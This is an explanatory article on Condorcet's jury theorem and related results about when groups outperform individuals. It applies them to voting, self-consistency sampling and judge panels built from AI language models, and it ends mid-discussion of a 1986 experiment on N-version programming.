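# Condorcet's jury theorem, the diversity prediction theorem and groups of AI agents

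## Groups that vote, average or solve problems together

Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote is more likely to be right than any single member, and under which adding members makes it more likely still. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published it in 1785. It is the oldest and best known of several theorems about when a group outperforms its members. Researchers have recently used these theorems to explain, and sometimes to justify, groups of AI systems that vote on answers, pool forecasts or check each other's work.

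### Voting, averaging and improving

In a vote, each member picks one answer and the group adopts the answer with the most support. The winner has a majority (more than half of the votes) when there are two possible answers, but may have only a plurality (more votes than any other answer) when there are more. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if every voter is right more often than wrong and the voters err independently.

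Averaging suits questions whose answer is a number. The standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), is a competition to guess the weight of an ox, which the English scientist Francis Galton came across at a cattle fair in 1906. Galton used the median, the guess with as many above it as below, and it was within 0.8% of the true weight. Much of the later theory uses the mean instead. According to the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their predictive diversity, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

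Members of a group can also take turns improving a single solution. One programmer writes a routine, another makes it faster, someone else starts from that version, and they stop when nobody can improve it further. In 2004 the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page published the "diversity trumps ability" theorem about groups that work this way: under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a large pool of problem solvers beats a team made up of the best individual solvers.

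These results do not carry over from one task to another. A jury cannot average "guilty" and "innocent", and a vote among fifty people who each name a different weight for the ox has no winner. Similarly, a proof that varied teams find better solutions does not show that varied electorates vote better.

### A correct answer that exists beforehand

All three theorems assume that some answers are better than others, and that which answers are better doesn't depend on who belongs to the group, how its members deliberate or how it combines their views. This holds when logicians vote on whether an argument is valid, or when climate scientists estimate the global temperature in 2100. Correctness may come in degrees. A verdict is right or wrong, but an estimate can miss by a little or a lot, and a routine can run faster or slower.

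The condition is easy to violate. Friends who vote on where to eat may just be reporting their tastes, in which case no outcome is a mistake. Presidential elections are harder to classify. Voters may be judging which candidate would best promote the public good or which would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and a choice that is correct by one standard can be wrong by the other. Duncan Black, the economist who rediscovered Condorcet's theorem in the 1950s, dismissed the idea that elections have an independent standard of correctness. Philosophers also dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. Even if moral facts do not exist independently of society, the theorems can apply to a standard that a society has constructed for itself, provided it did so before the vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

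Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, describe a person who shows one medical scan to several diagnostic systems. One system finds nothing concerning and another raises the possibility of cancer. One of them is right, but the person sees only the verdicts. Such disagreement is normal even in a very good group. In their calculation, 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two of them disagree with the rest about 61% of the time.

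### Competence, independence and correlation in one coin

Take a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and let heads stand for a correct vote. That 60% is the voter's competence, usually written *p*. Now let three voters each toss such a coin. Their votes are independent: knowing that one coin came up heads tells nobody anything about the others. The chance that at least two of the three come up heads is

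0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, somewhat more often than one voter. With 101 voters the figure is about 98%. Competence below one half turns the arithmetic around. If each coin lands heads only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and more voters make things worse.

Suppose instead that one person tosses the 60% coin and everybody copies the result. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but so is the majority, however many people copy.

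Most real groups lie somewhere between these cases. If the voters share a single toss on half of the questions and toss separately on the other half, each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority of three is right only 62.4% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 79%. Majorities are less accurate here than with entirely separate tosses because of error correlation, the degree to which voters are wrong on the same questions beyond what their individual error rates imply. Two voters who always toss separately are both wrong on 16% of questions (0.4 × 0.4), compared with 28% when they share the toss on half of the questions.

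Correlation does not require copying, or even contact. Two jurors who never speak to each other can both believe the same lying witness.

### From Condorcet to machine learning

Condorcet's idea attracted early statisticians, among them Pierre-Simon Laplace and Siméon Denis Poisson, who wrote in 1837 on the accuracy of majority verdicts in criminal juries. Interest then seems to have lapsed for over a hundred years, as Grofman, Owen and Feld recount in *13 theorems in search of truth*, until Black came upon Condorcet's work and wrote about it in 1958. The name "Condorcet jury theorem" seems to date only from 1975, when Bernard Grofman used it in a comment on a model of democracy. Machine-learning researchers later applied the same reasoning to ensembles, which combine the outputs of many classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), often by a vote. In a random forest, which the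 statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, each classifier learns from a different random sample of the data and considers only a random selection of features at each step, so the classifiers make different mistakes. Creating variety this way costs very little, but developing a leading AI model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody trains a hundred such models just to get variety, so people who build groups of them mostly have to use whatever variety they can find.

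### What a language model is, and why its answers vary

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. After the words "The study found that", for example, a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with smaller probabilities spread over thousands of other tokens (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). To write an answer, the program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. Developers set the model's numerical parameters, called weights, by training it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

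A program that always took the most probable token would, in principle, give the same answer to the same question every time, but the text tends to be dull and repetitive. Most systems therefore sample, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. An early difference can grow because every later token depends on the ones before it. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe a customer-support system that receives the same message in several runs and asks a clarifying question in one, checks the account in another and recommends escalation to a human in a third. They also list causes unrelated to sampling, which remain even if the random-number generator is fixed. Web pages and databases change between runs, and the provider's servers may process requests in different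 batches, which can shift the probabilities slightly.

Two runs of one model on the same question are therefore rather like two tosses of one coin, with a bias that depends on the question. The runs are separate but use the same weights, so on a question that the model usually gets wrong, most of its runs will be wrong.

In computer science an agent is usually something that acts and adapts. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adjust what they do. The theorems need much less. For their purposes an agent is a language model, or one run of it, that gives an answer, an estimate or a vote. The trained model on which it runs is its base model, and ten agents may share one base model or run on ten. (Developers often give "base model" a narrower meaning, a model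 that has completed only the first stage of training.)

### The main forms of AI group

The simplest group consists of repeated samples from one model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to write out its reasoning step by step, sampled 40 outputs for each question and kept the most frequent final answer. This method, which they named self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. People usually describe it as a majority vote, though the winning answer needs only a plurality.

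Wang and colleagues conjectured that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that wrong reasoning is likely to produce scattered answers. That is plausible for long calculations, which can go wrong in many ways, but much less plausible for a question with one tempting wrong answer. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can count. It can't pick the most common of forty essays unless someone supplies a way to decide when two essays agree.

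A panel is a fixed set of agents whose votes or estimates are combined. Its members often run on different base models, in the hope that models with different training will make different mistakes. According to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), organisations increasingly use such panels to verify facts, review code and screen decisions, but language models often make mistakes on the same cases.

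Agents can also talk to one another before they settle on an answer. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, 2026) describes multi-agent debate as several agents criticising each other's outputs and refining their reasoning over repeated exchanges. This comes closest to having agents take turns improving a solution, although many such systems still finish with a vote. Discussion can make each agent more competent, since an agent may learn from the others, but it also gives them shared material that they may all get wrong.

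An AI judge is a model used to grade, compare, approve or reject another system's output. Most early evaluations used one large model as the judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues instead used a panel of smaller models from different developers' families, which outperformed the single large judge across six datasets at less than a seventh of the cost. Panels can also use rules other than majority voting. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines committees that accept AI-written database code only when every judge approves it. Unanimity is the strictest case of a *k*-of-*n* rule, which accepts an output only if at least *k* of the *n* voters approve it.

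### Why people build them

People pool answers from AI models partly because no single model is always right and users often cannot check its answers themselves. Pooling is also easier with models than with human jurors, since assembling twelve people takes weeks. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question twelve times in a minute, without new training or labelled data.

Averaging scores from several models is also useful when there are too many judgements for people to make. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on 300 patient records and required four scores for each diagnosis. That came to more than 10,000 judgements, which no panel of doctors could feasibly supply. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored every diagnosis separately, and the researchers took the mean. The results generally agreed well with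 300 scores from human experts, though the models were consistently stricter. The three models also agreed closely with each other, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than the comparison with human scores, because judges with the same bias agree just as closely as accurate ones.

*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (November 2026) uses three AI classifiers to decide whether speakers in recordings of city council meetings are members of the public. The classifiers share a base model and differ only in the examples and context they receive. Individually they are right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time, and their majority vote is right 87.7% of the time. The paper cites Condorcet's theorem as motivation and treats the gain as what one would expect under "weak positive correlation", but the correlation appears to be stronger than that. If the classifiers were independent,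 their majority vote would be right 94.3% of the time, and 72% to 74% of each classifier's errors would be on recordings that the other two got right. The actual share was 24% to 30%.

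## Condorcet's jury theorem

In Condorcet's theorem, an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and the group adopts the majority's answer. The voters are independent and have the same competence *p*, which is greater than one half but less than 1. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises each time *n* increases from one odd number to the next, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows without limit.

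The exact chance comes from the binomial formula. The probability that exactly *h* of the *n* voters are right is C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *n*. A majority needs at least (n + 1)/2 correct votes, so its chance of being right is

Pₙ = Σ C(n, h) pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

For voters who are right 60% of the time, this gives the 0.648 of the earlier coin example when there are three of them. For five it gives

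10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that if 51 independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 92.6% of the time. A much smaller group can be even more reliable if its members are more competent. According to Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, if 13 voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time.

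This convergence is very slow when each voter's chance of being right is close to one half, though people often describe it as fast. If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 is right only 73.7% of the time. Grofman also found an approximate formula for how much larger a group must be to make up for less competent voters. It implies that a group whose voters are right 55% of the time must be about four times as large as one whose voters are right 60% of the time to be equally reliable.

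Swapping *p* and 1 − *p* in the binomial formula swaps the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect majority, so when *p* is below one half, the majority of an odd-sized group becomes less accurate as the group grows. Five voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 31.7% of the time, and 101 of them only about 2% of the time. When *p* is exactly one half, the majority of any odd-sized group is right half the time.

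### Proving the two conclusions

The limit follows from the law of large numbers: as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles ever closer to *p*. The majority is wrong only if that share falls below one half, which means that it has strayed from its expected value by more than p − ½. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard bound on how often an average strays, caps the probability of this at

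p(1 − p) / (n(p − ½)²),

which shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. At p = 0.6 the cap is 24/n. That is crude (it allows 101 voters an error rate of 24%, when the true rate is about 2%), but it is enough to prove the limit.

Convergence to 1 does not prove that each enlargement of the group makes a correct majority more likely. A sequence can fall for several steps and still converge to 1, so that claim needs a separate argument.

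Suppose two voters join a group of n = 2k + 1. They can change the outcome only if the original group was split as evenly as possible, k + 1 votes to k, and both newcomers side with the minority. They turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹ × p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability C(n, k) pᵏ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵏ × (1 − p)². Subtracting the second from the first gives

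Pₙ₊₂ − Pₙ = C(n, k) (p(1 − p))ᵏ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

This is positive whenever *p* is between one half and 1. For instance, going from three voters to five at *p* = 0.6 adds 3 × 0.24² × 0.2 ≈ 0.035, which raises the probability of a correct majority from 0.648 to 0.683. Voters have to join in pairs because, if a fair coin settles ties, a group of four is exactly as reliable as a group of three.

### When some voters are better than others

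Suppose one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.324, that the best voter and exactly one other are right is 0.432, and that only the two weaker voters are right is 0.036. The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so the group would do better to let its best member decide.

Adding more 60% voters at first makes the majority slightly less accurate. With four of them alongside the 90% voter, the majority is right 78.6% of the time. Its accuracy then rises, but doesn't exceed the best voter's until the group has 33 members. Accuracy still approaches 1 as the group grows, but it no longer rises steadily.

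Sometimes the majority's accuracy also fails to approach 100% as the group grows. If the 90% voter joins 100 people who toss fair coins, the majority is right about 53% of the time, and adding more coin-tossers moves that figure towards 50%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same can happen even when every newcomer is slightly more accurate than a coin toss, if the competence of successive newcomers falls towards one half quickly enough.

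Ben-Yashar and Paroush (2000), in *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem*, proved a weaker guarantee that holds even in small groups. If everyone in an odd-sized group of three or more is right more than half the time, the majority is more likely to be right than a member picked at random, though not necessarily more than the best member. In the example above, a random member is right 70% of the time and the majority 79.2%. Accuracy also rises steadily with group size if each larger group is a fresh random draw from the same population, rather than the old group plus some weaker members. This second result doesn't cover someone who starts with the best available AI model and then adds the second best, the third best and so on, because those models aren't drawn at random.

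In a large group, not everyone has to be competent for the majority to be reliable. Owen, Grofman and Feld showed in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that if average competence stays at a fixed level above one half, the majority's reliability tends to 1 as the group grows, however unevenly competence is spread. If the average stays at a fixed level below one half, reliability tends to 0. If the average is exactly one half, reliability ends up between 39% and 61%, depending on the spread.

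In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the voters' average competence is above 50%. If one voter is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, their average competence is 52%, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time. Conversely, if two voters are each right 72% of the time and one is always wrong, their average competence is 48%, but their majority is right 51.8% of the time.

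### Weighting the votes

A group that knows how good its members are can give the better ones more weight. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). One of their examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel, who share a goal but differ in how well they judge which decision will achieve it.

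Suppose that the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A voter with competence *p* is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote for an answer if it is correct as if it is incorrect. For a 90% voter that factor is 9, and for a 60% voter it is 1.5. Because the votes are independent, the factors for everyone on the same side multiply, and the side with the larger product is more probably right. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. The best rule is therefore to give each voter the weight

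log(p / (1 − p))

and adopt the answer with the greater total weight. No other rule can be right more often, since this one always picks the more probable answer given the votes.

In natural logarithms, the 90% voter in the example gets a weight of 2.20 and the 60% voters get 0.41 each. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81, which is too little to outvote the best one, so the weighted rule always gives the best voter's answer and is right 90% of the time. Six 60% voters could overrule the best voter if they all disagreed with it. If the best voter were right less than about 69% of the time, the other two could overrule it, and the weighted rule would always give the same result as a simple majority.

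The voters in Condorcet's theorem are equally competent, so they get equal weights, and simple majority rule is already the best rule for them. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A voter who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so the group should count that vote for the other side.

However, this requires knowing the voters' competences, and Berend and Sapir point out in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability* that these are often unknown. One way to estimate them without knowing any correct answers is to count how often each voter agrees with the majority. Grofman and colleagues compare this to marking a true-false exam without an answer key. When votes are independent, more competent voters agree with the majority more often. But the estimates can be badly wrong when voters share the same mistakes, because those voters also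 agree with one another.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, a large group can be likely to choose the correct one by plurality vote even if each voter is right less than half the time. List and Goodin assume that voters are independent and all have the same probabilities of choosing each answer. They prove that if each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any other single answer, the correct answer is also the most likely plurality winner, and its chance of winning tends to 1 as the group grows.

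The first part of the proof pairs each election result in which a wrong answer wins with the result in which that answer and the correct one swap vote counts. The correct answer wins in the second result, which is more probable because the larger count now belongs to the answer voters are likelier to choose. Summing over all such pairs for a given wrong answer shows that the correct answer wins more often than that wrong answer. The limit again follows from the law of large numbers. As the number of voters grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the probability that a voter picks it, so the likeliest answer eventually leads.

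The table gives some of List and Goodin's calculations, with ties counted as failures.

| Chance that a voter picks each answer (correct one first) | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51%, 49% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 26.8% | 33.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 41.0% | 60.5% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 51.2% | 77.0% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
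| 35%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% | 50.6% | 88.3% | 97.4% | nearly 100% |

The group's accuracy depends mostly on the correct answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer. The voters in the last row, who are right 35% of the time, do better as a group than those in the third row, who are right 40% of the time, because their mistakes are scattered. If a wrong answer is the most popular choice, a large group will almost certainly adopt it.

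This applies directly to self-consistency, which takes a vote among repeated samples from one model. If the prompt and settings stay fixed, the samples for a question are independent draws with the same probabilities. More samples therefore make the vote more likely to be right on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct, and more likely to be wrong on the rest.

Voters who rank all the answers supply more information than a plurality vote uses. List and Goodin simulated how much this information helps, deriving each voter's ranking from the same probabilities by drawing the first choice at random, then the second from the remaining answers, and so on. With 51 voters and chances of 40% for the correct answer and 30% for each of two wrong ones, plurality finds the correct answer 66.6% of the time. The Coombs system, which repeatedly eliminates the answer that most voters rank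 last, finds it 75.5% of the time. List and Goodin conclude that the rules perform about equally well once a group is reasonably large. That holds for most of their cases, but a difference of nearly nine percentage points is substantial for a panel of 51.

### What a split vote reveals

The theorem gives the chance, before anyone has voted, that the majority will be right. Someone who has seen the votes wants to know instead how likely this particular majority is to be right.

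Return to two answers, equally likely beforehand, and independent voters of equal competence. Let *m* be the majority's margin, the number of votes on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), and each vote against divides them by the same amount, so opposing votes cancel in pairs. Only the margin is left, and the majority is right with probability

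1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵐ).

Neither the size of the group nor the winning percentage appears in the formula. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows how odd this is by comparing a unanimous jury of 12 with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The larger jury's verdict is more likely to be correct, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the larger jury's verdict is 99.7% likely to be correct and the unanimous jury's is 99.2% likely.

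Most people would trust the unanimous jury more, with good reason. If jurors were right 60% of the time, about 600 out of 1,000 should have agreed, and a 507–493 split would almost never happen. The split is evidence that the jurors are barely better than chance. As Goodin and the philosopher David Estlund observe, a large electorate that divides 60 to 40 must have an average competence of about 0.6 or about 0.4. By the same reasoning, the 1,000 jurors are right about 50.7% of the time at best, and at that competence a margin of 14 makes the majority only about 60% likely to be right. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson formalize the problem by treating every level of competence as equally likely at first, then updating on the vote. The probability that the majority is right then depends on the size of the jury as well as the margin.

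List identifies two further conditions for the formula to hold. The first is that both answers are equally likely before the vote. If only 1% of defendants are guilty, a 12–0 vote by 60% jurors makes guilt about 57% likely, not 99.2%. The second is that jurors are equally good at recognising guilt and innocence. If they are better at recognising innocence, an evenly divided jury is more likely when the defendant is guilty, so a pair of opposing votes counts slightly towards guilt instead of cancelling out. For a fixed margin in favour of conviction, a larger jury then makes guilt more probable.

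When some voters are worse than chance, a larger majority is not always more likely to be right. Grofman and colleagues give the example of two voters who are right 80% of the time and a third who is always wrong. A two-to-one majority of these voters is right two times out of three, but a unanimous vote is always wrong because it includes the third voter.

### Why reliable panels still disagree

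Disagreement becomes more common as a panel grows, even while its majority becomes more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues define a visible split as one with at least two votes on each side. Writing q for 1 − p, its probability is

1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p).

The two subtracted terms cover the cases in which at most one voter is right or at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as *n* grows, so a visible split becomes nearly certain at any level of competence below perfect.

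If *p* is below 0.8, a visible split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 0.8 or above, it never does. The probability of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly like pⁿ, and that of a wrong majority roughly like (2√(pq))ⁿ, where q = 1 − p. These rates are equal when p² = 4pq, or p = 0.8. Below that level, the probability of near-unanimity shrinks faster. A visible split first becomes at least as likely as a correct majority with 6 advisers at p = 0.6, 14 at p = 0.7 and 32 at p = 0.75.

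Adding advisers still makes the majority more reliable after a panel crosses the boundary. With p = 0.7, a panel of 14 advisers is both split and right about 89% of the time. The margin is more useful than the boundary to a person reading the verdicts. Those 14 advisers produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6.

A split also doesn't indicate whether the majority is wrong. Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change the formula, so advisers who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right 70% of the time.

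In all of these figures, *p* is the competence on the question at hand, whereas published accuracy figures for AI models are usually averages over many questions. Sasahara and colleagues consider 14 advisers who are right 51% of the time on half of the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, an average of 70%. Their votes on each question are independent, but their majority is right only 76.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% if each adviser had a 70% chance of being right on every question. The majority is almost always right on the easier half but is right only 52.9% of the time on the harder half.

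## Why independence and competence are hard to have together

The 14 advisers in Sasahara and colleagues' last example never influence one another, and their votes on any given question are independent. But some questions are harder than others, so the advisers' errors are correlated across questions, which violates the independence that Condorcet's theorem assumes. If one adviser got a question wrong, it was probably a hard one, and the chance that a second adviser got it right falls from 70% to 58%.

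### Common causes

Suppose a government asks a group of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from communicating. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) uses this example to show how their votes can still be correlated. The economists read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will wrongly predict growth. They may also have learned the same faulty theory about how the prices of financial products move. Even bad weather could make their errors coincide, if it gave them all headaches.

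A common cause is anything that affects more than one vote. According to a principle the philosopher Hans Reichenbach published in 1956, events that do not affect one another but coincide more often than they would by chance must have common causes, and they become independent once those causes are held fixed. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but it does not remove their common causes. For language models, common causes include overlapping training text and the wording of the question.

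*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) gives an extreme example. Suppose we know how 99 of the first 100 voters voted, and all 99 were wrong. Something about the case is almost certainly misleading, so the remaining voter is probably wrong too, even though nobody influenced that voter.

### Holding the facts fixed

Votes also have private causes, such as whether a juror slept well or was listening when the witness spoke. If all the common causes are fixed, only private causes can vary, and knowing that one juror slept badly doesn't help predict whether another did. The votes are then conditionally independent, meaning that, given the facts, knowing whether one juror is right does not change the probability that another is.

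The conditional jury theorem uses this weaker kind of independence. It assumes that, whatever the facts are, the voters are independent given those facts and share the same competence, which is above one half. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows through odd sizes, and its reliability tends to 1. The proof applies Condorcet's theorem separately to each possible set of facts and averages the results.

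The theorem does not specify which facts to hold fixed when judging whether votes are independent. Most authors fix only the correct answer. This removes one source of dependence, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe in a later handbook chapter. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, one juror's correct vote makes it more likely that the defendant is guilty, and so more likely that the other jurors are right. But even with the defendant's guilt fixed, two jurors' votes may be dependent because both heard the same lying witness. Independence becomes plausible only when the witness reports, the laboratory results and the heat in the courtroom are fixed as well.

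Holding all of this fixed undermines the competence premise, because competence must then exceed one half under every possible set of facts. Some sets of facts are very misleading. An innocent defendant may confess to protect the real murderer, or may look exactly like the murderer in security footage. Attentive jurors will mostly convict, and the few who reach the right verdict may do so because they missed the evidence.

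Competence is much easier to defend as an average over a broad class of cases, such as all criminal trials, because misleading cases are presumably a minority. Dietrich adds that anyone who noticed they were wrong more often than right could reverse every judgement. But across such a class the evidence varies from one trial to the next, so the votes are dependent again.

| Facts held fixed | Independence | Competence above one half |
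| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer | Implausible | Plausible |
| The correct answer and all common causes | Plausible | Implausible, because some cases are misleading |

This is Dietrich's dilemma. One can invent questions that satisfy both premises, but real questions rarely do. Dietrich thinks people miss the problem because they defend competence by thinking of trials in general and independence by thinking of one particular trial, when both premises must hold in the same sense.

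An observer also cannot easily check whether voters are competent on the case at hand. An observer at a trial may see that the evidence points strongly to guilt and predict that nearly every juror will convict. The jurors' competence is then close to 1 if the defendant is guilty and close to 0 if the defendant is innocent. The observer cannot tell which without already knowing whether the defendant is guilty, which is the question the jury is there to decide.

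### Allowing for misleading questions

Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the two plausible premises, independence given all the facts and competence on average, are not enough for the jury theorem even when combined. In their example, each voter is right 99% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 49% of the time on the other half, which averages to 74%. As the group grows, it becomes nearly always right on the easy questions and nearly always wrong on the hard ones, so its accuracy falls towards 50%. The fall is slow because 49% is so close to one half, and a group of 1,001 is still right about 63% of the time.

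Their solution, the competence-sensitive jury theorem, keeps the assumption that votes are independent given all the facts, but replaces high average competence with a "tendency to competence". All voters must have the same competence on each question, and for any ε, a competence of ½ + ε must be at least as common as a competence of ½ − ε. So 0.7 must occur at least as often as 0.3, and 0.51 at least as often as 0.49. The example above violates this because 0.49 occurs half the time and 0.51 never does.

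Under these premises the majority still becomes more reliable, or at least no less reliable, as an odd-sized group grows. Recall that adding two voters to a group of n = 2k + 1 changes the majority's chance of being right by

C(n, k) (p(1 − p))ᵏ⁺¹ (2p − 1).

The product p(1 − p) is the same at ½ + ε as at ½ − ε, while 2p − 1 changes sign but not size. The gain on a question with competence 0.7 therefore equals the loss on a question with competence 0.3. If questions with competence ½ + ε are at least as common as questions with competence ½ − ε for every ε > 0, the losses cannot outweigh the gains.

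The limit, however, is usually below 1. By the law of large numbers, a huge group is right whenever *p* is above one half and wrong whenever it is below. When *p* is exactly one half, the facts are neutral and the majority is right half the time. Accuracy therefore tends to

P(p > ½) + ½ P(p = ½),

the probability that the facts favour the truth plus half the probability that they are neutral.

In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's illustrations, a voter's chance of being right is 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 or 0, on 10%, 20%, 35%, 20%, 10% and 5% of questions respectively. Across all questions, one voter is right 57% of the time and a majority of three 58.7%. As more voters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches a limit of 65%, the share of questions on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Better evidence can raise that limit if it turns misleading questions into ones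 on which voters tend to be right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one possible exception, in which every new voter brings new evidence. For example, doctors might each run a separate test for a virus on the same patient and vote based only on their own result. If each test is right more than half the time, and nothing can make all of them fail together, the majority's reliability tends to 1 as more doctors vote. A flaw in the test's design would break the second condition.

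### Repeated samples of one model

Repeated samples from one language model fit the theorem's idea of independence unusually well. The causes they share include the model's weights, its training and the wording of the question, and all of these stay fixed when the same question is asked with the same settings.

As more samples from a model vote on a question, the plurality winner tends to be the model's most frequent answer. Apart from ties, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, prove this and check it on 13 models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They used up to 90 samples per question to estimate how often a model gives each answer, then predicted the accuracy of votes among up to 30 samples from those frequencies. The predictions were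 off by less than half a percentage point on average. Some of the samples used to estimate the frequencies were also used in the votes, so this is better evidence that the samples are independent on each question than that the method can forecast accuracy on new questions.

The gap between the limit and the accuracy of a single sample depends on how accuracy varies across questions. The table shows two invented models answering questions that have two possible answers. Model A is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Model B is right 90% of the time on two fifths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest.

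| | 1 sample | 3 samples | 13 samples | 101 samples | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 70% | 76% | 80.7% | 80.0% | 80% |
| Model B | 63% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 40% |

For three samples, the chance that at least two are right is 3p² − 2p³. This is 0.896 when *p* is 0.8 and 0.216 when *p* is 0.3, so Model A's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.76.

Neither model has a tendency to competence. Model A is right 30% of the time on some questions but 70% of the time on none, and Model B is right 45% of the time on some but 55% of the time on none. The formula for the limit still holds, but accuracy isn't guaranteed to rise steadily with more samples. Model A's accuracy peaks at 13 samples and then falls slightly, because by then additional samples barely improve accuracy on the questions it usually gets right and still reduce accuracy on those it usually gets wrong.

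Model B is the more worrying case. A majority vote of three samples is more accurate than a single answer, so a developer who tested only three would conclude that voting works and might pay for more samples. By nine samples, the vote is less accurate than a single answer, and with enough samples it is right only on the two fifths of questions that the model finds easy. Each sample is right 63% of the time on average, which would have been more than enough for Condorcet's theorem if the samples had been independent across questions.

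### Separately written programs

Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system adopts the majority's output. The argument for this was that if each program fails rarely and independently of the others, two will almost never fail on the same input. Engineers put pairs of separately written programs into the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and into Swedish railway signalling, where a disagreement between the two programs turned the lights red.

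Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The 27 resulting programs then ran on one million more random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

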